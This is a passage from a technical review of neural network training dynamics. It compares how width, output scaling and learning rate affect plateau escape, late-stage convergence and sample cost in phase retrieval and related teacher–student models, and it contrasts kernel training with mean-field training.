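| infinitely many | 0.50 | 1,960 | 5.4 million |

Ignoring the term inside the logarithm, infinite width reduces the number of examples by a factor of (12 + Δ)/(2 + Δ). This factor is 6 without label noise, 4.3 for Δ = 1 and 1.8 for Δ = 10. It shrinks as the noise grows because averaging over neurons does not reduce label noise. With the logarithm's term included, the factor without label noise is 7.1 for d = 1,000 and 6.4 for d = 1,000,000. Ten neurons already provide most of this reduction.

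A constant factor of six can matter more in practice than the logarithm. In 1,000 dimensions, a single neuron needs 13.8 examples per dimension. By the same formula, an infinitely wide network needs that many only when d reaches about 20 trillion. Still, in every row of the table, the number of examples per dimension grows without limit as d increases.

These counts are estimates because the formula treats p as fixed while d tends to infinity, uses a linear approximation near the plateau, and leaves out sampling noise, which can shift the counts noticeably for d = 1,000, especially for wide networks at large learning rates. Arnaboldi and colleagues simulated SGD at several widths, keeping γ/p constant, and the results agreed well with the formula. They also trained the output weights in networks of 20 and 50 neurons in 1,000 dimensions. The largest overlap grew in almost the same way up to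 the escape, although training looked very different afterwards. They expect the conclusion to hold, up to constants, for other activations and targets with information exponent 2. The counts include only examples, and each step takes about p times as much computation with p neurons as with one.

### A lucky neuron

With many random neurons, some start closer to w⋆ than others. For a random neuron, d·m² behaves like the square of a standard Gaussian variable, and the largest of p such squares is about 2 ln p. The best neuron therefore starts with a squared overlap of roughly (2 ln p)/d instead of 1/d.

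For p = 1,000 this is an improvement by a factor of about 14. But the escape time depends on the logarithm of the starting value, and ln 14 is only 2.6. In a million dimensions, where ln d is 13.8, the best neuron would reach an overlap of order one about 19 per cent sooner than a typical one. With a million neurons instead of a thousand, it would do so about 24 per cent sooner. Removing the logarithm altogether would require a number of neurons exponential in d.

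In the network above, a lucky neuron contributes only 1/p of the output. If one neuron in 1,000 has reached w⋆ while the others have made no progress, the loss has fallen by about 0.2 per cent. A visible drop depends on the average of mⱼ², which is close to 1/d in nearly every wide network. The escape time of a wide network therefore depends little on whether its start is lucky or unlucky, which is why the two ways of averaging it give the same result.

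### Teachers with several neurons

Bocchi, Regimbeau and colleagues (2026), in *Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks*, tested whether a wider student benefits more when the teacher has several neurons, and so more directions to find. Their teachers average p⋆ quadratic neurons with perpendicular weight vectors. The student's weight vectors can also change length, which the calculation for one teacher neuron did not allow.

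In their equations, the student's weight vectors first adjust their lengths. Starting from one, each squared length settles at p/(p + 2) within a time that does not depend on d. The loss falls somewhat during this phase, although the student has learned nothing about the teacher's directions. Then the plateau begins. For small learning rates, with time measured as the learning rate multiplied by n/d, every student–teacher overlap grows at the rate

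8/(p p⋆),

while the overlaps between student neurons shrink at the rate 16/(p(p + 2)). (The simplified equation in the paper lacks the minus sign that its full equations give for this second rate.) No neuron influences another's progress until the overlaps are large.

The factor 1/p in the growth rate again reflects the scaling of the gradient. In numerical solutions for a three-neuron teacher, Bocchi and colleagues found that the best learning rate grows roughly linearly with p. If the learning rate is proportional to p, the factor cancels. With starting overlaps of variance 1/d, the loss has then fallen on average by a fraction

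(4/d)(e^(16t/p⋆) − 1) / (1 + 2/p⋆ − p/(p + 2))

by time t. The width appears only in the denominator, which is the loss on the plateau. The time constant p⋆/16 depends on the teacher alone, because each teacher neuron accounts for only 1/p⋆ of the label and so exerts a weaker pull when there are more of them.

Suppose the teacher has three neurons and the drop is 10 per cent. Under the formula, widening the student from three neurons to infinitely many shortens the escape time by 13.5 per cent for d = 1,000 and by 4.6 per cent for d = 1,000,000. The percentage reduction shrinks because width subtracts a fixed amount from a logarithm that grows with d. This comparison keeps the learning rate exactly proportional to the width, so it excludes any further gain from less erratic steps.

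The Hessian on the plateau leads to the same conclusion. For every p⋆ directions in which the loss curves downwards, there are

d − p⋆ − p/2 − ½

directions in which it is flat to second order. In 1,000 dimensions with three teacher neurons, a student with three neurons has 9 downhill directions and 2,985 flat ones, a ratio of 0.30 per cent. For a student with 100 neurons the ratio is 0.32 per cent. Each additional neuron can turn towards any of the three teacher directions, but it also adds almost a thousand directions in which nothing happens.

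Width has a much larger effect on the set of solutions. The quadratic network's output depends only on the matrix Z, so rotating the student's neurons into one another leaves the output unchanged. The zero-loss solutions therefore form a surface of dimension p p⋆ − p⋆(p⋆ + 1)/2. For a three-neuron teacher, this dimension is 3 with three student neurons and 294 with 100. Bocchi and colleagues compare this landscape to a lake, and that of single-neuron phase retrieval to a golf hole. The larger set of solutions is no easier to find from the plateau, because the rate of escape depends on the slope near the start.

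### More neurons than input dimensions

Both calculations keep the width fixed while the dimension grows, which leaves open whether a network with more neurons than inputs could escape faster. Sarao Mannelli, Vanden-Eijnden and Zdeborová (2020), in *Optimization and Generalization of Shallow Neural Networks with Quadratic Activation Functions*, studied widths of at least d. The neurons' lengths are free to change. Gradient flow on the population loss then depends only on the matrix Z and the teacher's matrix Z⋆. With each neuron's velocity again equal to −p times its gradient,

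dZ/dt = 4[tr(Z⋆ − Z) Z + (Z⋆ − Z)Z + Z(Z⋆ − Z)].

This equation has the same form at every width, and a short calculation turns it into a lower limit on the escape time. For a one-neuron teacher, let S = w⋆ᵀZw⋆, which is the average over neurons of (wⱼ·w⋆)². The equation gives

dS/dt = (12 − 4 tr Z) S − 8‖Zw⋆‖² ≤ 12S,

since the trace of Z is never negative. S can therefore grow no faster than e^(12t). Neurons of length one start with S equal to 1/d on average. The loss is at least (1 − S)² while S is below 1, so it cannot fall below ¼ until S has reached ½. From S = 1/d, this takes at least

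t = (1/12) ln(d/2),

whether the network has one neuron or infinitely many. This bound needs no linear approximation and no assumption about how p and d grow. It applies to gradient flow on the population loss for this target, and other algorithms may behave differently.

The actual growth is slower than the bound allows. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues followed the eigenvalues of Z in an infinitely wide network whose neurons initially point equally in all directions, so that all the eigenvalues start equal. Their approximate analysis treats the trace of Z as negligible during the growth and gives an escape time of (1/12) ln(2d) in the time units used here. In their full equations, however, the trace settles near 1, the teacher's value, before the eigenvalue along w⋆ has grown much. That eigenvalue then grows like e^(8t), and the escape takes about ⅛ ln d. A single neuron of fixed length also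 takes about ⅛ ln d, so infinite width does not change the leading term.

### Fewer examples but not less time

Width can save far more than a constant factor when training reuses a fixed set of examples. For a one-neuron teacher and noiseless labels, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues proved that gradient flow from a random start brings the empirical loss to zero whenever p is at least d. Whether the resulting solution is the teacher depends on the number of examples, n. With up to 2d examples, the probability that other positive semidefinite matrices also fit the data tends to one as d grows. With more than 2d examples, there is a positive probability that only the teacher's matrix fits, in which case any solution with zero training loss must be the teacher.

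Because Z has no negative eigenvalues, about 2,000 examples rule out most alternatives when d = 1,000. Without this restriction, ruling out every alternative would take about 500,000 examples, since a general symmetric matrix has d(d + 1)/2 free entries. The theorem does not prove that recovery becomes certain just above the lower threshold, but extrapolations from simulations with 4, 8 and 16 inputs agree with that threshold.

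A single student neuron seems to need more data. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues cite simulations in which gradient descent without extra neurons needed about 7d examples. In 1,000 dimensions, extra neurons would reduce the number of examples needed from about 7,000 to about 2,000. On a fixed training set, a narrow network can get stuck in minima that the population loss does not have.

The threshold of 2d examples contains no logarithm, unlike the count for one-pass SGD. In a million dimensions, slightly more than 2 million reused examples can be enough to identify the teacher, while an infinitely wide network needs about 5.4 million fresh ones just to lower its loss by 10 per cent. One-pass SGD uses new examples at every step, so it needs more data the longer it stays on the plateau. Full-batch training reuses the same data, but it still has to amplify a squared overlap of order 1/d. The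 estimate that this takes time of order log d comes from the population loss, and Sarao Mannelli and colleagues describe the speed of training on the empirical loss as hard to analyse. They simulated how training progresses over time with only eight inputs, which is too few to test how the time grows with d.

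## When extra neurons slow training, and how the learning rate decides it

In phase retrieval, extra neurons shorten the first plateau by a constant factor at best, and in other problems they can make the end of training much slower. In *Over-Parameterization Exponentially Slows Down Gradient Descent for Learning a Single Neuron*, Xu and Du (2023) studied a student network, the sum of p ReLU neurons, trained to match a single ReLU neuron v on the population loss with Gaussian inputs. Yehudai and Shamir had proved in 2020 that the loss falls exponentially when the student has one neuron, but Xu and Du showed that it falls only like 1/t³ when the student has two or more. Because the ReLU has information exponent 1, there is no initial plateau, and training slows only once the student nearly matches v.

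### Neurons that cancel one another's errors

Xu and Du explain the slowdown with two student neurons that start as mirror images on either side of the teacher. Let v have length one, let u be a unit vector perpendicular to it, and write

w₁ = hv + bu, w₂ = hv − bu.

Gradient descent preserves the symmetry. The forward part h approaches ½ exponentially fast. The two vectors then add up to v, and only the sideways part b is still wrong.

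On inputs that activate both neurons, the sideways parts cancel and the output is exactly right. On inputs that activate neither, the teacher's output is zero too. The student makes errors only on inputs that activate one neuron but not the other. The share of such inputs is proportional to b and the squared error on them to b², so the loss is proportional to b³. For small b it is 4b³/(3π), which gives

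db/dt = −(2/π)b².

After a long time b is about π/(2t), and the loss is about π²/(6t³).

A single neuron with the sideways error b has no partner to cancel it. Its loss is about ¼b² and its gradient is proportional to b, so the loss falls like e^(−t). The same error produces a larger loss in a single neuron than in one with a partner, so gradient descent corrects it quickly. The table gives the time each student needs once its loss has reached 0.001.

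| Target loss | One neuron | Two mirrored neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 6.9 | 106 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 13.8 | 1,170 |
| 10⁻¹² | 20.7 | 11,800 |

More generally, suppose the loss rises like zᵏ with the distance z from the minimum in the flattest direction. Under gradient flow, the loss then decays exponentially for k = 2 and like t^(−k/(k−2)) for larger k. This gives 1/t³ for k = 3. For the surplus neurons of a quadratic network, k = 4, which gives the 1/t² rate that Martin and colleagues found.

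### What the lower bound requires

Some special starts, unlike the mirrored pair, avoid the slowdown. If all student neurons are identical, or all point in the teacher's direction, the loss falls exponentially at any width. To cover random starts, Xu and Du took each neuron's component perpendicular to the teacher and defined Z as the sum of the distances between these components over all pairs of neurons. They proved that Z shrinks no faster than 1/t, and that the loss is at least of order Z³/p⁵. A single neuron forms no pairs, so Z is zero and the bound does not apply.

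A random start with two or more neurons avoids the exceptional cases with probability one. Identical directions are also unstable, because gradient flow drives apart perpendicular components that point in nearly the same direction.

The lower bound holds for gradient flow with high probability if the input dimension is at least of order log p and the starting weights have lengths at most of order p^(−4226). For two neurons this is about 10^(−1272), far below the smallest positive number that double-precision arithmetic can store. This limit on the weights probably reflects the method of proof, since Xu and Du saw the same slowdown in experiments with starting weights of standard deviation 0.1.

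The theorems establish the power of t but give little information about how the slowdown grows with width. The upper bound on the loss, which holds for gradient descent, increases like p⁴, while the lower bound decreases like p^(−17), so the bounds do not show whether ten surplus neurons slow training more than one does.

### Zero eigenvalues at the solution

Smooth activations lead to a similar slowdown. In *Soft Mode in the Dynamics of Over-realizable On-line Learning*, Richert, Worschech and Rosenow used the S-shaped activation of Saad and Solla, one-pass SGD and small learning rates. In the older version of this model, the student sums its neurons' outputs, and surplus neurons shrink to zero. Richert and colleagues averaged the outputs instead, and every neuron learned something. With two teacher neurons and four student neurons, two student neurons imitate each teacher neuron. A student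 with two neurons converges exponentially. In wider students, the loss decays exponentially for a short time and then as 1/t².

With four student neurons, four parameters describe deviations from the solution. Linearising the equations of motion in these parameters gives two negative eigenvalues, about −0.11 and −0.011 times the learning rate, and two zero eigenvalues. The zero eigenvalues belong to changes in which two neurons that imitate the same teacher neuron move by equal amounts in opposite directions. Their average stays the same, so to first order nothing pushes them back. Third-order terms do push them back, and the deviation shrinks like 1/√t. The loss depends on the fourth power of this deviation, so it falls like 1/t².

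Bocchi and colleagues counted such directions in quadratic networks. At a zero-loss solution, the Hessian has (d − p⋆)(p − p⋆) zero eigenvalues besides those that come from rotating the neurons into one another. In d = 1,000 dimensions with p⋆ = 3 teacher neurons, a student with p = 3 neurons has none of these extra zero eigenvalues, and a student with p = 6 has 2,991. The rotations cause no delay because the loss stays at zero along them, but along the other directions the loss rises with the fourth power of the distance from the solution.

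### A slow finish is not a slow start

The length of the first plateau depends on the input dimension, which affects the size of the initial overlaps, and hardly at all on the target accuracy. The slow final phase takes longer when the target loss is lower. Lowering the target by a factor of 1,000 multiplies the training time by 10 if the loss falls like 1/t³, and by about 32 if it falls like 1/t². Someone who stops training at one per cent of the initial loss may not notice the difference.

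Slow convergence near the solution is also easier to fix. The gradient shrinks faster than the distance to the solution, so the learning rate can safely increase. *Gradient descent with adaptive stepsize converges (nearly) linearly under fourth-order growth* (2024) combines ordinary steps with occasional long ones, whose learning rate grows exponentially during training. It proves nearly exponential convergence for Xu and Du's problem with two student neurons. With a constant learning rate of 1.5, gradient descent stays slow on the same problem. *A short proof of near-linear convergence of adaptive gradient descent* (2026) gives a simpler argument for convex functions.

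Another remedy is preconditioning, which multiplies the gradient by a matrix that enlarges the steps in some directions. *Preconditioned Gradient Descent for Over-Parameterized Nonconvex Matrix Factorization* (2025) proposes it for a problem closely related to quadratic networks. A surplus neuron of length ε has a gradient of order ε³, so dividing its step by ε² would make the neuron shrink exponentially.

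### Plateau length and the learning rate

Width can also appear to lengthen a plateau. In the model of Richert and colleagues, the plateau for a two-neuron teacher has a loss of about 0.0058 at every student width p, but its length is proportional to p when all students use the same learning rate. A student with six neurons therefore needs three times as many examples to leave the plateau as a student with two. If the learning rate instead grows in proportion to p, the curves for different widths coincide.

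In Bocchi and colleagues' quadratic networks, the learning rate that halves the loss with the fewest examples also grows linearly with p. If they had kept the learning rate fixed when comparing escape times, width would have slowed the escape in proportion to p.

Averaging permits larger steps because each neuron has less influence on the output. With learning rate η and a scale factor s in front of the sum, one step moves each neuron by an amount proportional to ηs. This changes the output in proportion to ηs² per neuron, or ηs²p for all p neurons. Training becomes unstable when a step changes the output by much more than the error it should correct, so the largest usable η is proportional to 1/(s²p). The table applies this to neurons whose length does not depend on the width.

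| Scale s | Change in output per step, fixed η | Largest usable η |
|---|---|---|
| 1/p | proportional to 1/p | proportional to p |
| 1/√p | independent of p | independent of p |
| 1 | proportional to p | proportional to 1/p |

At a fixed learning rate, widening the network therefore slows training when s = 1/p and speeds it up when s = 1, until the network is so wide that training diverges. Neither result is much evidence about the effect of width itself. Xu and Du's student network sums its neurons' outputs, and in the middle of training its forward error shrinks at a rate proportional to ηp. A wider student gets through this phase faster only if η doesn't have to be lowered to keep training stable.

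Averaging also reduces the random fluctuations of the output, a benefit that a change of units does not explain. This is why Arnaboldi and colleagues found a saving of up to a factor of six in phase retrieval without label noise.

The learning rate makes another result in favour of width harder to interpret. Richert and colleagues found that, with noisy labels and a learning rate of 1, the final error fell roughly as 1/p for students with p = 2, 4 and 6 neurons. At a fixed learning rate, one example changes the output of a wider averaging network less. Smaller steps alone would reduce the error that label noise leaves behind, so the comparison does not separate their effect from any other benefit of width.

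### A head start for wider students

Wang and Abernethy (2021), in *Understanding How Over-Parametrization Leads to Acceleration*, reached a more favourable conclusion about width in phase retrieval. They trained students with 1, 3 and 10 quadratic neurons on 200 examples with 10 inputs, all used at every step. The wider students left the initial slow phase in fewer steps. Of the ten learning rates they tried, 0.2 worked best at every width, and the wider students were still faster at that rate. They concluded that a larger effective step cannot fully explain the acceleration.

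The student networks sum their neurons' outputs, and each neuron starts with a length of about 0.01. While all the neurons are short, they barely affect one another, and each neuron's component along the teacher grows by a factor of 1 + 3η per step. The output depends on the sum of the squares of these components, which starts p times larger with p neurons than with one. A student with p neurons therefore starts √p times further from the origin, a local maximum of the loss where the gradient is zero.

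In this approximation, a typical single neuron takes 1.9 units of time to reach the teacher's length, and ten neurons take 1.5. At the learning rate of 0.001, that is about 1,900 steps for one neuron and 1,500 for ten. A single neuron with starting weights √10 times larger would be as fast as the ten.

For quadratic neurons, a sum of p neurons trained at rate η behaves exactly like an average trained at rate ηp whose neurons are √p times longer. Wang and Abernethy's constant learning rate for a sum is therefore equivalent to Bocchi and colleagues' rate for an average, which is proportional to p. The faster escape comes from the initialization. When Wang and Abernethy's network is rewritten as an average, its neurons start with lengths that grow like √p, while Arnaboldi, Bocchi and their colleagues start neurons at the same length whatever the width.

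Wang and Abernethy use simulations, not a proof, to support the idea that neurons interact weakly. They also state that students of every width converge exponentially fast at the end of training, but their proof fails for students with more than one neuron. The proof relies on the loss curving upwards in every direction near a solution. With surplus neurons it doesn't, so the end of training is slow again.

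### Steps, examples and arithmetic

In one-pass SGD, training in fewer steps also uses fewer examples, but it does not necessarily take less arithmetic. A step computes p inner products with d terms each and then updates pd weights, which takes about 4pd operations.

The table uses Arnaboldi and colleagues' formula for a 10 per cent drop in the loss, with a million inputs, no label noise and the best learning rate for each width.

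| Neurons | Steps and examples | Arithmetic relative to one neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.5 million | 1 |
| 2 | 14.0 million | 0.81 |
| 5 | 7.5 million | 1.08 |
| 10 | 6.2 million | 1.8 |
| 100 | 5.5 million | 15.8 |

A student with two neurons needs the least arithmetic. A student with 100 neurons needs 84 per cent fewer examples than one with a single neuron, but almost 16 times as much arithmetic. Label noise further reduces the benefit of width, and once its variance exceeds roughly 2, a single neuron needs the least arithmetic.

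A wide network can still be the better choice. If examples are scarce, the extra arithmetic may be worth doing to save them. On hardware that processes all neurons in parallel, a step with 100 neurons may take no longer than a step with one, in which case training time is proportional to the number of steps.

On the plateau that Richert and colleagues studied, extra width does not reduce the number of examples needed, so nothing offsets the added arithmetic. When the learning rate is proportional to the width, a six-neuron student needs as many examples as a two-neuron student and three times the arithmetic. When both use the same learning rate, the six-neuron student needs three times the examples and nine times the arithmetic. In the slow final phase of training, the wider student also needs more steps, and each step takes more arithmetic.

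### Added linear layers as a preconditioner

Arora, Cohen and Hazan (2018), in *On the Optimization of Deep Networks*, found a form of overparameterisation that can speed up training at almost no cost. They took a linear model and replaced its weight vector w with a product, such as a vector times a single number. The new model has one more layer but represents the same functions, so any change in speed comes from the optimization alone. For N layers, one output, small steps and suitably balanced starting weights near zero, the product follows

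dw/dt = −‖w‖^(2−2/N) [g + (N − 1)g∥],

where g is the gradient of the original loss and g∥ is its component along w. The factor in front makes the steps longer as the weights grow. The second term in the brackets favours the direction in which the weights have already moved, much as momentum does. Together they act as a preconditioner. The width of the added layers does not appear in the equation, and in experiments hidden layers with 1 and 100 neurons converged at similar speeds.

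The benefit of an added layer depends on the loss. Suppose the loss is the fourth power of the error, divided by four, and each of two examples determines one weight, with target values of 10 and 1. Starting from zero, the first weight diverges unless the learning rate is below 2/10² = 0.02. At that rate, the second weight takes about 250,000 steps to come within 0.01 of its target. Trained alone, it could use a rate 100 times larger and would need about 2,500 steps. With an added layer, the steps can be short while the first weight's error is large and lengthen as that weight approaches 10, which then speeds up the second weight.

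Arora and colleagues tested this on 2,565 gas-sensor measurements, tuning the learning rate separately for each depth. Networks with two and three layers converged much faster than the plain linear model with the fourth-power loss, but slightly slower with the squared loss. On the fourth-power loss, the three-layer network trained by gradient descent also beat the plain model trained with the adaptive methods AdaGrad and AdaDelta, though not with Adam, now the standard adaptive method. In a small convolutional network for handwritten digits, splitting each fully connected layer into two linear ones added about 15 per cent to the parameter count and clearly sped up training.

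*Lecture Notes on Linear Neural Networks* (Cohen and Razin, 2024) states that the advantage has no upper limit. When the loss raises the error to an even power, four or higher, there are regression problems on which the plain model is slower by any chosen factor, even if each model uses its best fixed learning rate. The comparison applies to a step-by-step version of the equation above, which only approximates gradient descent on the separate layers.

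The squared loss can benefit too, if the slowest weights are also the ones that must grow largest. *The critical slowing down in training diffusion models* (2026) describes such a case. A diffusion model generates data by removing noise, guided by a function called the score. In the paper's simplified model, the score is linear, and a component of the data with variance C requires a weight of 1/C. With one layer, the error in this weight shrinks at a rate proportional to C, so the model learns components with small variance slowly. With two equal layers, the rate near the solution is the same for every C, because the larger weight exactly offsets the smaller variance.

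The same preconditioner slows the start of training because the factor ‖w‖^(2−2/N) is tiny near zero. If ‖w‖ is 0.001, it makes the steps 1,000 times smaller with two layers and about 180,000 times smaller with eight. In Arora and colleagues' gas-sensor experiment with small starting weights, the four-layer network made no visible progress until about step 65,000, and the eight-layer network made none even after 100,000 steps. Both stayed near the saddle at the origin during that time. When the layers started close to the identity matrix instead, far from that saddle, both networks made progress immediately and converged faster than the plain model.

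## Whether the kernel regime avoids the plateau, and what it costs in data

The kernel proofs rule out a plateau, while the escape calculations show one at every width. Both results can hold at the same width because they assume different output scales and concern different losses.

### Lazy training is a choice of scale

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, call training lazy if the model stays close to its linear approximation around the starting weights throughout. They show that this requires neither a neural network nor a large width. If the output of any smooth model starts at zero and is multiplied by a factor α, each weight change has α times the effect, so the weights need to move only 1/α times as far. Over a fixed training time, in suitable units, the output differs from that of the linear approximation by order 1/α.

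For the squared loss, training is lazy if the quantity

κ = (initial error) × (size of the output's second derivatives) / (size of its first derivatives)²

is much smaller than 1. For the two-weight network with output uv, this is |1 − uv|/(u² + v²). At u = v = 0.01, close to the saddle, κ is about 5,000. At u = 10, v = 0, it is 0.01. From there v only has to move to 0.1, u hardly changes, and the loss falls at a rate of at least 200. At the origin itself κ is infinite, and no output scale helps, because the gradient remains zero.

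For a network with one hidden layer and a random initialization whose average output is zero, Chizat and colleagues showed that κ is at most of order 1/√p + 1/(sp). As the width grows, both terms vanish if s = 1/√p, but the second stays constant if s = 1/p. *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (2023) therefore stresses that infinite width alone does not make training lazy.

### The same network with and without a plateau

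In phase retrieval, we can calculate how the scale affects the plateau. Suppose the student has p quadratic neurons, arranged in pairs. Both neurons in a pair start with the same random unit weight vector, but their output weights are +1 and −1, so the student's initial output is zero. We subtract the mean from the labels and from each neuron's output. If p is much larger than d, the neurons cover all directions almost evenly, and gradient flow on the population loss keeps the student's output equal to a multiple f of the target.

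Write f = U − V, where U comes from the positive neurons and V from the negative ones. With each neuron's velocity equal to −1/s times its gradient,

dU/dt = 8(1 − f)U and dV/dt = −8(1 − f)V.

Both start at c/2, where c = sp/d. Their product stays constant, so U + V = √(f² + c²) and

df/dt = 8(1 − f)√(f² + c²).

The loss, (1 − f)², falls at a relative rate of 16c at the start and 16√(1 + c²) at the end. The table gives the results for d = 1,000. Its fifth column compares the time needed to cut the loss by 75 per cent with the time this would take if the loss fell at its final rate throughout.

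| Scale s | Neurons | c | Starting rate / final rate | Time / time at final rate | Growth of positive neurons along w⋆ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/p | any large number | 0.001 | 0.001 | 11 | 45-fold |
| 1/√p | 100,000 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 2.5 | 2.5-fold |
| 1/√p | 1 million | 1 | 0.71 | 1.35 | 1.6-fold |
| 1/√p | 100 million | 10 | 0.995 | 1.00 | 1.05-fold |

The saddle is at U = V = 0, where no neuron has a component along w⋆. It exists at every scale, but its distance from the starting point depends on c. With s = 1/p, c is 1/d at every width, and f takes about ⅛ ln(2d) units of time to reach ½. With s = 1/√p, c is √p/d, so the plateau disappears only when the width is well above d², which is a million neurons in this example. The criterion of Chizat and colleagues gives the same condition, because κ is 1/(2c) for this network.

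A run can also satisfy a geometric bound and still have a plateau. The relative rate never drops below 16c, so the loss falls at least as fast as e^(−16ct) in every row of the table. With s = 1/p, this bound only guarantees progress within time of order d, although the actual escape takes time of order log d.

The calculation assumes many more neurons than input dimensions. Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019) proved in *Limitations of Lazy Training of Two-layers Neural Networks* that the linear approximation cannot represent the target when there are fewer neurons than input dimensions. Each neuron's tangent model can only produce terms that contain its starting weight vector, so the model misses any part of the target perpendicular to all the starting vectors. In high-dimensional phase retrieval, their formula gives the missing share of the label variance as (1 − p/d)², for p neurons and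 d input dimensions. In 1,000 dimensions, this is 25 per cent with 500 neurons, 1 per cent with 900 and zero with 1,000 or more. A single fully trained neuron can also reach zero, but only after it leaves the saddle.

### Regression on products of coordinates

In the kernel regime, the tangent kernel of a wide quadratic network is proportional to (x·x′)², apart from the subtracted averages. Training is then linear regression on the products xⱼxₖ of input coordinates, with target matrix w⋆w⋆ᵀ. Because this matrix is the same for w⋆ and −w⋆, the regression has only one solution. Its gradient is non-zero at the start, whereas the gradient for a neuron perpendicular to w⋆ has no component towards either w⋆ or −w⋆.

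However, the regression treats the matrix as d(d + 1)/2 unrelated coefficients, or 500,500 for d = 1,000, although w⋆ has only 1,000 entries. This number also limits the learning rate under one-pass SGD, because it equals the average squared length of the vector of suitably scaled products. With the best learning rate and no label noise, each example reduces the expected loss by a fraction of about 2/(d(d + 1)). The table compares this with a single neuron trained at its best learning rate.

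| | 10% drop, d = 1,000 | 90% drop, d = 1,000 | 10% drop, d = 1,000,000 | 90% drop, d = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel regime | 53,000 | 1.15 million | 53 billion | 1.15 trillion |
| One neuron | 13,800 | 27,300 | 34.5 million | 48 million |

In 1,000 dimensions, the single neuron uses about half of the examples needed for a 90 per cent drop to achieve the first 10 per cent. In a million dimensions, that share rises to 72 per cent. In the kernel regime, it is less than 5 per cent at any dimension. The kernel regime still needs more examples than the single neuron even for the first 10 per cent, whereas an infinitely wide mean-field network would need only 1,960 in 1,000 dimensions. Scaling up the output of a wide enough network avoids the saddle at zero overlap but raises the number of examples from order d log d to order d².

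### The theorems behind the d² cost

Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues proved in *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension* (2019) that this data requirement applies to every kernel that depends only on the angle between two inputs, however the regression is solved. The tangent kernel of a fully connected network of any depth has this property if its weights start as independent Gaussian variables with mean zero and the same variance within each layer. The result assumes that the inputs are uniform on a sphere in dimension d, and that d tends to infinity. With fewer than d^(ℓ+1−δ) examples, for any fixed δ > 0, no method based on such a kernel beats the best polynomial of degree ℓ. With more than about d^ℓ log d examples, kernel ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large coefficients) matches that polynomial, under mild conditions on the kernel.

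For phase retrieval, the best degree-1 polynomial approximation to the target is a constant, so a kernel method learns essentially nothing about w⋆ from d^1.9 examples. Slightly more than d² log d examples are enough to fit the target. *Universality of kernel random matrices and kernel regression in the quadratic regime* (2024) derives the training and test errors between these two sample sizes, when n/d² approaches a constant. *Generalization error of random features and kernel methods* (Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari, 2021) extends the theory to other input distributions, including the corners of a hypercube, and to networks with a finite number of fixed random neurons.

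These theorems give powers of d rather than sample sizes for a particular d. *Beyond NTK with Vanilla Gradient Descent* (2023) does state an explicit lower bound on sample size for targets of degree k, but for k = 2 and d = 1,000 the bound is far below one example. A counting argument in Hsu (2025), *Dimension lower bounds for linear approaches to function approximation*, gives a useful number.

A kernel method's prediction is a weighted sum of n functions, one for each training input. The labels affect the weights but not the functions, so the prediction always lies in a space of at most n dimensions. If N possible targets are uncorrelated with one another and have variance 1, a space of n dimensions can capture at most a fraction n/N of their variance on average. For inputs with d coordinates, each ±1, the products of two different coordinates are N = d(d − 1)/2 such targets, or 499,500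 for d = 1,000. A kernel method that guarantees a mean squared error of at most 0.1 on every one of them therefore needs at least 449,550 examples. This bound holds for any kernel and any training inputs, provided that the inputs are chosen before any labels are known.

For phase retrieval with a random w⋆ and inputs on a sphere, the same argument gives N = 500,499. The table's 53,000 examples for a 10 per cent drop are close to the minimum of about 50,000. For a 90 per cent drop the minimum is about 450,000, so reusing examples could cut the 1.15 million that one-pass SGD needs by more than half, but the number needed would still be of order d².

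The gap is wider for targets that are not polynomials. Ghorbani and colleagues note from earlier work that if the teacher is a single neuron with a suitable smooth activation, gradient descent on a single student neuron can learn it from about d log d examples. A kernel method still misses the high-degree part of the target with any polynomial number of examples in d. A small experiment in *Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent* (2022) shows the same effect. The target combined polynomials of degree 2 and 4 in one direction of a ten-dimensional input. A 100-neuron network that learned the direction fitted both parts, while the tangent kernel fitted only the degree-2 part.

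### Zero training loss without learning

The kernel convergence theorems do not conflict with this lower bound, because they concern the training loss. A wide lazy network trained on 3,000 phase-retrieval examples in 1,000 dimensions can fit all of them at a geometric rate, but by the counting argument it explains on average at most 0.6 per cent of the variance on new inputs. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues' threshold of about 2,000 examples does not apply here, because the linear approximation allows matrices with negative eigenvalues.

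A geometric rate can also be too slow to be useful. Chizat and colleagues trained two convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes, with standard scaling and with the output multiplied by ten million. The table gives the accuracies.

| Network | Training, standard | Test, standard | Training, lazy | Test, lazy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, widened | 99.9% | 89.7% | 61.0% | 61.7% |
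| ResNet, widened | 99.4% | 91.0% | 55.0% | 56.7% |

The lazy networks had enough weights to fit every training image, but the eigenvalues of their tangent kernels varied so widely that training stalled far from zero loss. This stalling depends partly on the network's design. In earlier work by others, a linearised convolutional network built to avoid it reached 77.4 per cent accuracy, which is still well below that of the standard networks.

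Chizat and colleagues also varied the size of the starting weights for a 50-neuron ReLU student with 100 inputs, trained to match a three-neuron teacher. With small starting weights, SGD on the population loss reached a low loss. With large ones, training was lazy and stopped at a higher loss. At intermediate sizes, the loss was still falling slowly when the experiment ended, so choosing an intermediate size can make training slower than choosing a small or large one.

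### Plateaus outside the saddle picture

The kernel regime also has plateaus when a target contains polynomials of several degrees. *Learning time-scales in two-layers neural networks* (Berthier, Montanari and Zhou, 2023) cites earlier work showing that kernel regression learns the part of degree ℓ after a time of order d^ℓ. The population loss is flat between these times because the kernel's eigenvalues for different degrees are far apart. These plateaus don't involve saddles, since the loss of a linear model is convex.

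Berthier and colleagues studied the same kind of target in the mean-field regime, with infinitely many neurons and output weights that learn 1/ε times faster than the weight vectors. For small ε, the network fits the target's constant part first, then the linear part, the quadratic part and so on, with a plateau before each new degree. The linear part appears at a time of order √ε log(1/ε), the quadratic part at order ε^(1/4) and the cubic part at order ε^(1/6). For ε = 10⁻¹², the last two times are 0.001 and 0.01, up to constants.

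None of these times depends on d. One-pass SGD therefore needs only on the order of d examples to learn the part of each degree ℓ, compared with d^ℓ in the kernel regime. In 1,000 dimensions, the quadratic part takes thousands of examples instead of a million, up to constants. Berthier and colleagues proved this sequence in special cases and supported it elsewhere with approximate calculations and simulations.

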